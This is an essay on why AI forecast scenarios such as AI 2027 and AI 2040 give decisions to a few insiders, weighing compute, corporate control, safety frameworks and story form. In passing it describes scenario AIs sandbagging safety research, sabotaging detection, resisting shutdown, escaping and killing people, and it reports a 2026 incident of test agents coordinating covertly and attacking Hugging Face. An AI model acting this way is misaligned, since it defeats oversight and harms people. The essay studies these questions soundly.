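# Why AI scenario writers centre a few elite insiders as decision-makers

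## Who makes the decisions in well-known AI scenarios

An AI scenario is a dated, concrete story of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop, written as a forecast, a warning or a recommendation. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, which runs from the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 to a world transformed by superhuman machines. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. The scenario has had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an August 2026 interview with Kokotajlo for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

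In most of these scenarios, a very small number of people decide the fate of everyone alive: the heads of one or two companies, a president, some advisers and the Chinese leadership. Voters, legislatures and smaller countries tend only to pressure or support them. Critics and defenders disagree about why the writers give so few people the decisions, and their disagreement is hard to judge without knowing the plots.

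A frontier company is one of the few firms that train the most capable AI models. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *AI 2027*, the misalignment comes from training. The company wants an honest system but can check honesty only on narrow technical questions, so training rewards whatever looks good to the graders, and the system's goals become finishing tasks and advancing research. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold lasting control over the world.

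Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call it fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. In the race version of *AI 2027*, the first AI that beats the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and one that far exceeds the best humans at every mental task arrives nine months later, in December. *AI 2027* adds that the real pace could be up to five times slower or faster. A branch point is the moment in a scenario when one choice determines which ending follows. The cast is the people and organisations that a scenario shows making choices, not those it shows only reacting.

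### Why people write them

Forecasts about AI are often too vague to be proved wrong. The online edition of *AI 2027* argues that writing a detailed story makes its writers notice questions they would otherwise skip, and lets readers check years later who was right. It compares the exercise to US military war games about Taiwan. Kokotajlo had some reason for confidence because he had written a rougher scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, that anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs.

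The stated goal of AI 2027 was predictive accuracy. Its writers started from the present and wrote the story a few months at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played wargames) and comments from more than a hundred people. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

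An AI scenario can be dated and concrete without following individual decision-makers such as presidents. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of stories from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), varies whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or spread out. In its "Plateau" story, AI runs into technical limits, American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open-source work while smaller, cheaper models spread. Regions, investors and a shortage of training data drive events.

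### The vote in *AI 2027*

The main company in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, an invented American firm a few months ahead of its rivals, including the Chinese company DeepCent. The group of people who matter is small well before the crisis. From early 2027 OpenBrain keeps its best system in-house. Outside the company, only a few dozen US officials know what it can do, along with Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years. When a staffer presents options up to full nationalisation, the President defers to advisers from the tech industry and leaves the company alone.

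By September 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. Agent-4 is misaligned and is sabotaging research that might expose it. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety-research tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been underperforming on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team circulates a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

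In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public, already suspicious of AI, turns on the company, encouraged by Chinese and Russian bots. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause.

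None of these people gets a vote. The White House is worried about misalignment, jobs and the power of a private firm, so it amends its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when OpenBrain's employees protest. This is one of the few places in the story where people outside the leadership visibly change a decision.

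The worried researchers make their case to the committee. Other researchers and some executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and monitoring at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment.

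Public pressure may be necessary for the slowdown, but it can't explain why the two endings differ. The leak, the outrage and the summits all come before the branch point, so the public is just as angry in the race ending, where its anger achieves nothing. The endings differ because a couple of committee members, whom the scenario never identifies, respond differently to that pressure. The order in which the team wrote the endings partly explains this. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then returned to the same moment to ask what would most likely leave humans in control. They think the slowdown vote is the better choice but recommend neither ending as a whole.

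The race ending of AI 2027 repeats the pattern with even fewer decision-makers. By November, Agent-4 has built a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. China's General Secretary, frightened by his own safety researchers' warnings and by the possibility that American AI could bring down his government, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. Most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He nods, and the race continues. The scenario covers this whole exchange, including public opinion, in four short sentences. AI 2027 gives December 2027 as the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

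In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to merge the five next-largest American AI projects into OpenBrain. The rival companies give up their independence in return for a place in the new structure. The committee grows to five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and nobody may change the AI's written instructions without the committee's approval. An election takes place during this period, and most voters want AI to stop. The committee debates how much its superhuman AI adviser may help the candidates and gives both parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of a whistleblower. The Vice President wins in November, after answering town hall questions about who controls the AIs by mentioning a group of experts and saying Congress would be too slow.

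This portrayal of the committee is not an endorsement. The scenario describes members fantasising about taking over the world, and a footnote likens the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", rulers who fix the character of every later generation. Even in this scenario, the insiders soon lose the initiative. By July 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems are negotiating directly with each other, and the two governments sign a treaty that the systems designed.

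### Later stories from the same group

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a few executives consider secretly instructing the AI to be loyal to them while it goes on professing obedience to the company and the government, but nobody does it. A companion story that the AI Futures Project published later in 2025 has a single decision-maker, the chief executive, who does give the instruction. Other people adopt the AI systems and come to rely on them, and he ends up in charge without a vote, a coup or any public moment of decision.

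Early in 2026 a research fellow working with the group changed two assumptions of *AI 2027*, so that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind and Agent-4 fights back when it faces shutdown. Many more people and institutions influence events in this version. A hospital's AI causes the deaths of four patients, protests follow, and Congress passes a law giving the Department of Energy access to frontier models for testing. The President orders Agent-4's shutdown. Agent-4, which has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then publishes itself online and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. More than a dozen governments, including India's and Brazil's, reject American terms and start using it. Iran attacks a data centre with drones.

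So middle powers can matter in a story from this circle when the author gives them decisions to make. The final settlement is still a bargain among three AI systems, which divide outer space among themselves. The White House learns of the whole bargain and accepts it, while other governments see only the accompanying arms-control treaty.

The group's largest project since then, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026, subtitled *Plan A*), is instead a recommendation. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project wrote in its announcement that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without "decisive action" by the two governments. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios'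 *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over about a decade instead of a single year.

In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Since neither side trusts the other, each sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and together they track down an estimated 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips. Other countries join later as observers who don't really vote. Alexander calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. The writers assume that America chooses well, but they have everyone else behave as they think those countries really would.

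*AI 2040* warns that the current AI race could leave "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual" in command of the only superintelligent systems, and its plan is designed to spread that power out. But in its story, this happens through one president's resolve. Voters act indirectly, by asking both candidates in the 2028 election what they will do about AI.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the United States does not act as a single unit. Private firms own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts hear the property claims, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. A reader who commented on the group's announcement asked why a government would sign a treaty that leaves such unpopular companies in private hands when it could simply seize them. The plan's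 authors do expect the leading companies to oppose the deal strongly, but hardlyworking1 points out in *Executive summary* that assuming a wise America lets them leave that fight out. This is a real weakness in a plan, but it should be treated with care as evidence of what the authors believe about power, because a recommendation has to address somebody who could carry it out.

### Two stories from outside the group

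Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* appeared in June 2024, before most of the AI systems now in use, and is now largely of historical interest. Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, that it would rapidly improve itself, and that the US government would step in with something like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The title refers to the few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco's AI companies, who he thought understood what was coming. His main actors are laboratory heads, national security officials and the Chinese leadership, similar to those in *AI 2027* a year later.

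*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story of AI takeover. A company called Galvanic sets its new system, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems using an enormous number of chips. During the run, Sable forms its own plans. It gets copies of itself out of the company, raises money, recruits human helpers and eventually releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. People then give it more and more resources in the hope of treatments. Galvanic's staff make an ordinary business decision to run and release a product, with no committee or close vote, and Sable makes nearly every consequential choice after that. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as invented and only the ending as a prediction. They think the human choice that counts is whether anyone builds such a system.

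The table sets the casts side by side.

| Scenario | Who chooses | Who only reacts | Who is absent, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Heads of frontier companies, US security officials, Chinese leaders | Congress, which pays; allied democracies, which join | Voters; workers outside AI |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Oversight Committee, OpenBrain's leaders, the President, China's General Secretary; then the AI systems | The US public, Congress, foreign governments, the losing side of the safety team | Courts, US states, trade unions |
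| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (2025) | A larger committee including former rivals; the President; then the AI systems | Voters, Congress, Europe, Russia | Courts, except as a worry for the committee; US states, trade unions |
| The chief executive's takeover (2025) | One chief executive | Officials and colleagues who rely on his systems | Anyone able to discover the hidden loyalty in time |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story (2025) | The AI; briefly, the company that runs it | Governments, doctors, the public | Any body that deliberates before the AI escapes |
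| Several competing AIs (2026) | Three US companies, the President, Congress, Chinese leaders, a dozen or more other governments, the AI systems | Protesters, people in the countries that host Agent-4 | Courts; the 2028 US election |
| *AI 2040* (2026) | The US President and the Chinese leadership | Other countries, AI companies, voters between elections | Courts, agencies and states able to refuse, in Friedman's reading |

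### The explanations on offer

The most direct explanation for why scenario writers centre a few insiders is that a few firms and officials really do hold the power to decide, and a fast, secret takeoff would leave them holding it alone. Readers can also follow a chief executive and a vote far more easily than many small adjustments in a market. The method may matter too, because a wargame has a limited number of players and a scenario meant for Washington will tend to feature the people its writers hope will read it. Several of the writers have worked inside the companies and policy groups they describe, so they may be writing about the world they know. They may also hold, knowingly or not, a version of the great-man theory, the view that exceptional individuals are the main cause of historical change. Structural accounts instead explain events by institutions, incentives, resources and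 competition, and they imply that a few insiders would matter much less than the scenarios suggest.

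## The case that a few people really do decide

The simplest defence of the scenario writers is that they are right about who would make the decisions. Their own version of the argument is the AI Futures Project's warning about a tiny group in sole command of superintelligence. It assumes that one company builds superintelligence first and that its AI systems obey somebody. If both are true, the tiny group will have sole command for some months. The systems will offer their controllers various ways to proceed, some of which will amount to taking over the world. The leading company needn't be far ahead. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead, and doesn't expect it to give up any of that lead for the sake of safety.

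The group regards this as a disaster, so its focus on a few people isn't a sign of admiration. It thinks the current race ends either in extinction or in a concentration of power that nobody can undo. It also guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger but carry on, perhaps because each thinks himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping.

Nobody can yet test this argument's conclusion, because it concerns machines that don't exist, but its premise that a few people decide can be tested now. That premise combines three claims: only a few firms can build the most capable models, only a few people inside each firm decide what happens to those models, and only a few officials have any say over the firms. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

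### How many firms can build frontier models

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and it is easier to measure who owns compute than who has influence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The companies that train AI models don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using, whoever owned it. OpenAI used the most, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That was a 17-fold increase in two years. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, was fifth with the equivalent of about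 0.6 million.

The cost of joining this group keeps rising. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The largest AI data centre that Epoch tracks, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's data include nothing comparable in China, though Epoch has looked harder at American sites than at others. In November 2026 it put a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

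Against this, the five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch's later estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million it thinks were running worldwide. The rest is used to recommend videos, serve cloud customers, and train and run smaller companies' models.

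That share could rise. In Epoch's rough illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world total, so they use about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch also notes that this might not happen, because once the leaders have absorbed the spare capacity, they could keep up their recent pace only if total spending on AI chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled every year.

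But chips are only one route to a capable model. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. If such models stay close behind the leaders, the leaders' decisions matter less. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score as the open-weight model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

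Other measurements also show a lag of months. Epoch AI's index of general capability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap is somewhat wider for hacking skills, where a British government institute put the best open models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These numbers weaken the "few firms" claim less than they might seem to. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real gap longer. Publishing a model's weights also spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to train its successor, and only a few firms publish the best open models. How much a three-month lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. In *AI 2027* it would be a third of the time between the first AI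 that outprograms the best humans and one that outthinks them at everything, but it hardly matters if takeoff lasts many years.

Another objection is that the leading firms' power is less secure than it looks. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, agreed in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI concentrates power in a few companies, and noted that the list of leading firms had barely changed in two years. But it called that power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", because the companies were losing money on an expensive product and had no steady income.

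Part of this is now out of date, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch. But the industry still depends on capital, because AI spending now takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Investors could therefore slow the whole industry without any chief executive choosing to, and scenario writers seldom depict this.

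"Few firms" is the best supported of the three claims. About five American companies can train models at the frontier, and a handful of Chinese companies are some months behind. The evidence for a single leader such as OpenBrain is weaker. The largest user of compute among the five had less than three times as much as the smallest, and the ranges for the top two overlap almost entirely.

The companies also depend on one another, which stories about a race tend to hide. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of the data centres that Musk built for xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting to a rival also gives Musk a kind of power over it.

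### Who controls each firm

The table sets each developer's compute beside the people who can choose its directors.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents, with Epoch's 90% range) | Who can choose the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | The board of the OpenAI nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes at the parent company, Alphabet |
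| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | A trust with a handful of trustees, for a majority of the board |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Elon Musk, through SpaceX shares that carry extra votes |

Meta is the clearest case. Its shares come in two classes, and Zuckerberg owns almost all of the class with extra votes. He controls 61% of the votes while owning roughly 13% of the company, according to the shareholder proposal in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI (Principles for Responsible Investment), a network of large investors. In 2026 some shareholders again asked the company to end the arrangement. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board recommended voting against the proposal, saying the current structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. The company counts eleven of its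 twelve nominees for director as independent, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide whether any of them gets a seat.

Page and Brin hold similar shares in Alphabet and have the final say over it, but neither is its chief executive. Musk has the final say at SpaceX and is also its chief executive.

Anthropic and OpenAI set out to prevent this sort of personal control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. At OpenAI, a nonprofit oversees the business. The nonprofit's board alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

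The hardest test of such an arrangement also took place at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with the board. They had the formal right to do so. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

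The board's decision to dismiss Altman lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

This episode is awkward for a scenario in which a committee's vote settles the matter. The directors had the legal authority, but the employees had the skills and Microsoft had the money and the chips, and without those the directors would have controlled a company that could do little. But the episode hardly shows that power is widely shared. No voter, regulator or court took part, and everyone who mattered either worked at OpenAI or had invested in it. *AI 2027* includes a similar event, in which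 OpenBrain's employees protest and the White House gives up its plan to replace the chief executive.

OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025, and the nonprofit kept its power over the company's directors. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by critics of the reorganisation, gives reasons to doubt that the nonprofit can use that power independently. The nonprofit and the company have the same directors, except for Zico Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had promised to name a second such director within a year and had not done so after ten months. The critics also found no sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company.

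So only a few people have formal control at each of the five developers. It is less certain how much power that control would give them in a crisis, and in the one full test so far, OpenAI's directors lost. Founders with a majority of the votes are probably harder to remove than those directors were, because they can replace a board that opposes them, but employees could walk out on them too.

### Who approves a model

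In *AI 2027*, the decisive vote is on whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company; the model is never released to the public. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they test models and when they hold them back, are much clearer about releasing a model to customers than about using it internally.

OpenAI's main document is its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025 and still in force in 2026. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, chaired by Kolter, can overrule the leadership and halt a release.

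The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed a model many other times. Kolter reported no resistance from the company. This is good evidence that a few part-time directors can at least postpone a release, although nobody outside OpenAI knows which models they delayed or why.

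Anthropic leaves the decision to even fewer people. Under the policy it adopted in 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's safeguards are sufficient to deploy a model, and they inform the board and the trust. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils of senior staff. Scenario writers who have fewer than a dozen people decide on a release are therefore following company policy.

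The rules on internal use are less settled. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers it, but in May 2026 the company published a second, weaker document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the second document, but that document is mostly about models deployed externally, so the company's commitments on internal use are largely voluntary. The critics' report makes this complaint only about OpenAI, but the plot of *AI 2027* depends on the same gap.

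An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed how a company can make decisions about its internal models. Since May, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly separate environments had been exchanging messages on an improvised board. Some staff noticed but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and copied several of its private code repositories. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

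*Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether Kolter's committee had heard about the earlier problems. If it had not, the choices that led to the attack were made by engineers and responders who each dealt with one piece of the problem, and the people who could have stopped the tests never had to decide whether to. Defenders of the scenarios can fairly answer that the senior people did step in when OpenAI slowed its training of new models in August while it added safeguards, but that was after the attack. It is well documented that a few people approve each release, but *AI 2027* depends on the much weaker claim that a few people decide what a company does with its models internally.

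### The President and the company heads

The American government's dealings with these firms look rather like a scenario. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Seven people agreed on two pages of rules for the most powerful AI systems in the United States, and Trump published them on his own social network. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own a large part of the chips, did not sign.

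The accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

The September text contained no dates. In early December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on some dates. Stan (2026) gives the schedule in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place and should aim to hold a board committee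 meeting. The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish.

Very few people negotiated all this, but the resulting accord is voluntary and gives officials no power to decide anything. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Similarly, an earlier executive order, from June, encourages developers to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Companies do not need government approval to release a model, and there is no equivalent of the Oversight Committee, on which government representatives vote.

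The scenario writers can reply that *AI 2027* is about an emergency, when presidents have powers they don't use in ordinary times. In its slowdown ending, the President merges rival companies under an existing law. The accord could also be an early step, since its text leaves open the possibility that legislation will eventually make sense, and the companies now regularly meet a small group of officials who could ask for more. This is a reasonable argument about what might happen, but the events of 2026 don't confirm it.

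Other officials also have a say, and the scenarios leave them out. OpenAI could not reorganise in 2025 without the agreement of the attorneys general, or chief legal officers, of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions. One requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety. Another guarantees that Kolter's committee can stop a release. California also wrote the safety law under which OpenAI can face penalties, and a court case revealed the committee's two delays.

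Two state lawyers therefore did more than the White House to determine who can legally stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

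## The case that stories need a few characters and a decisive moment

AI scenarios may have small casts partly because of how stories work, regardless of who holds power. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example, won 20 concessions from OpenAI through a long legal negotiation, and most of those concessions will matter only if something goes wrong later. A scenario writer might know all about the attorneys general and still leave them out, because their work offers no scene to write.

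### How a plot narrows the cast

A writer may believe that the course of AI depends on thousands of modest choices by investors, engineers, regulators and customers. "Investors became more cautious" would work in a report on October 2027, but a scene needs somebody who wants something and could choose otherwise. So the writer shows one fund manager refusing one loan. In the story, a single person has now slowed AI down, even though the writer still believes its course depends on many people.

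Readers can also keep track of only so many people. Smithsonian Magazine reported on a study that mapped who interacts with whom in the *Game of Thrones* novels. One of the researchers, the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, took the results as evidence that "good writers work very carefully within the psychological limits of the reader". Those novels run to thousands of pages. A scenario has far less room, so its writers tend to use a leader to represent a country and one firm to represent an industry. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, but this also reduced an industry with several leaders to one protagonist and some rivals in the background.

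A story with two endings is even more constrained. If both endings start from the same premises, the writer needs one event that could go either way on a particular date. A slow change in public opinion doesn't work, because it would begin long before the branch point and alter the part of the story that the endings share. A committee vote is close to ideal because it happens in one room on one day, and in *AI 2027* two of the ten members can reverse it.

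### How the writers of *AI 2027* worked

The drafting of *AI 2027* partly fits this account. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that their forecast is much less well grounded after 2026, because AI begins to speed up AI research and past trends are no longer a good guide.

The cast changes at about the same point. In the chapters on 2026, the stock market rises by 30%, junior programmers struggle to find work and 10,000 people protest in Washington. Apart from China's General Secretary, who commits his country to the race, few people make a choice that changes the course of events. The memo, the Oversight Committee and the vote all come in 2027, so individual decisions become important where the writers had the least data. One would expect this if the writers were using plot to fill a gap,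 but also if they were right that a fast takeoff leaves the decisions to a few people.

The team says it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending when it first completed the story. It added the slowdown branch, which went through several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome. The committee may have been in the story from the start, but only the second ending required its decision to be close.

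Scott Alexander rewrote the story as a volunteer, and the team credits him with the fun parts and itself with the boring parts. If he supplied only the style, the need to entertain came after the others had settled who would make the decisions in the story. But the team was writing a story from the first draft, so it always needed scenes and a sequence of events.

### The film-plot objection

In 2024, before *AI 2027* existed, the journalist Timothy B. Lee complained about this kind of story in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI. His main example is *The Imitation Game*, a film in which the wartime codebreaker Alan Turing and about six mathematicians design, build and run a codebreaking machine alone. The climax comes when Turing has an idea in a bar. In reality, codebreakers already knew that idea well. Thousands of people worked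 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Hundreds of people built the machines in several factories, and hundreds of women operated them.

Lee thinks that stories of AI doom simplify in the same way. They have a single moment that changes everything, like the red pill in *The Matrix*, and a single all-powerful machine as the villain. He was mainly criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI redesigns itself repeatedly, possibly within days or hours, and could come to control the world. Lee replied that AI was already helping to build AI, without any such moment. By his count, Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 described more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to prepare the training data. The paper also credited 736 people, up from about 170 for Llama 2. He expected that AI agents might write 80 to 95 per cent of the code for new models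 within a few years, again with no clear moment of takeover.

That part has held up well. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code, and its share grew gradually. But one reader commented on the article that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when the last few human bottlenecks disappear. If so, a gradual process could still end abruptly, and Lee's evidence about its early stages can't rule that out.

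The Bletchley Park example has a more basic limit, because it concerns who did the work, while AI scenarios are mostly about who makes the decisions. Thousands of people made the codebreaking possible, but few had any say in how Britain used the decrypted messages. Someone could accept Lee's account of the size of the effort and still think that a dozen people would choose whether to keep using Agent-4.

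A story's resemblance to a film is also weak evidence that it is false. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, like a scene from a film. Lee could fairly answer that a film would have ended there, before the staff revolt that brought Altman back.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci draws a more useful distinction in Scientific American's *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones* (2019). In psychological storytelling, events follow from the characters' inner lives. In sociological storytelling, the characters still make choices, but institutions, incentives and norms shape what they want and what they can do. Tufekci's test is whether the audience can imagine making the same choice in any character's place, including the villain's. Her best example besides the early seasons of *Game of Thrones* is *The Wire*, a television drama about Baltimore that focuses each season on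 an institution, such as the schools or the press. Both shows could kill off main characters and still continue their stories coherently.

Tufekci sees the psychological habit in writing about technology too, where many books and articles dwell on the personalities of people like Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. She thinks it is unreasonable to expect very different results from replacing one of them if the business models, regulation and competition stay the same. She connects the habit to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and our own by our circumstances.

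By Tufekci's test, *AI 2027* is more sociological than its critics acknowledge. Its chief executive and committee members have no names or life stories, and a rival two months behind gives them an obvious reason to carry on. Most readers could imagine voting to keep Agent-4. The exception is the branch point, where the story splits because two people vote differently in identical circumstances. Tufekci makes a similar complaint about the last season of *Game of Thrones*, in which a queen who has gradually grown more ruthless massacres a city on impulse. The script had already compared her family's madness to a coin toss.

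*The Wire* also shows that a story can work without a handful of heroes, although it had five seasons to do so. Story form makes a small cast easier to write, but not necessary. In the 2026 story with several competing AIs, which came from the AI Futures Project's own circle, more than a dozen governments make decisions.

### Why such stories convince people

Two lines of psychological research suggest that a story with named decision-makers will seem more believable than it should. The first concerns the rule that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own, because every case of both is also a case of each. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people break this rule. They described a woman called Linda, outspoken and concerned with social justice, to 142 students, and 85% said she was more likely to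 be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Forecasters did no better with scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding an event that could cause the suspension made it seem more than three times as likely. The effect was smaller among 245 students, who gave a 2.2% chance to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1% chance to a California earthquake causing such a flood.

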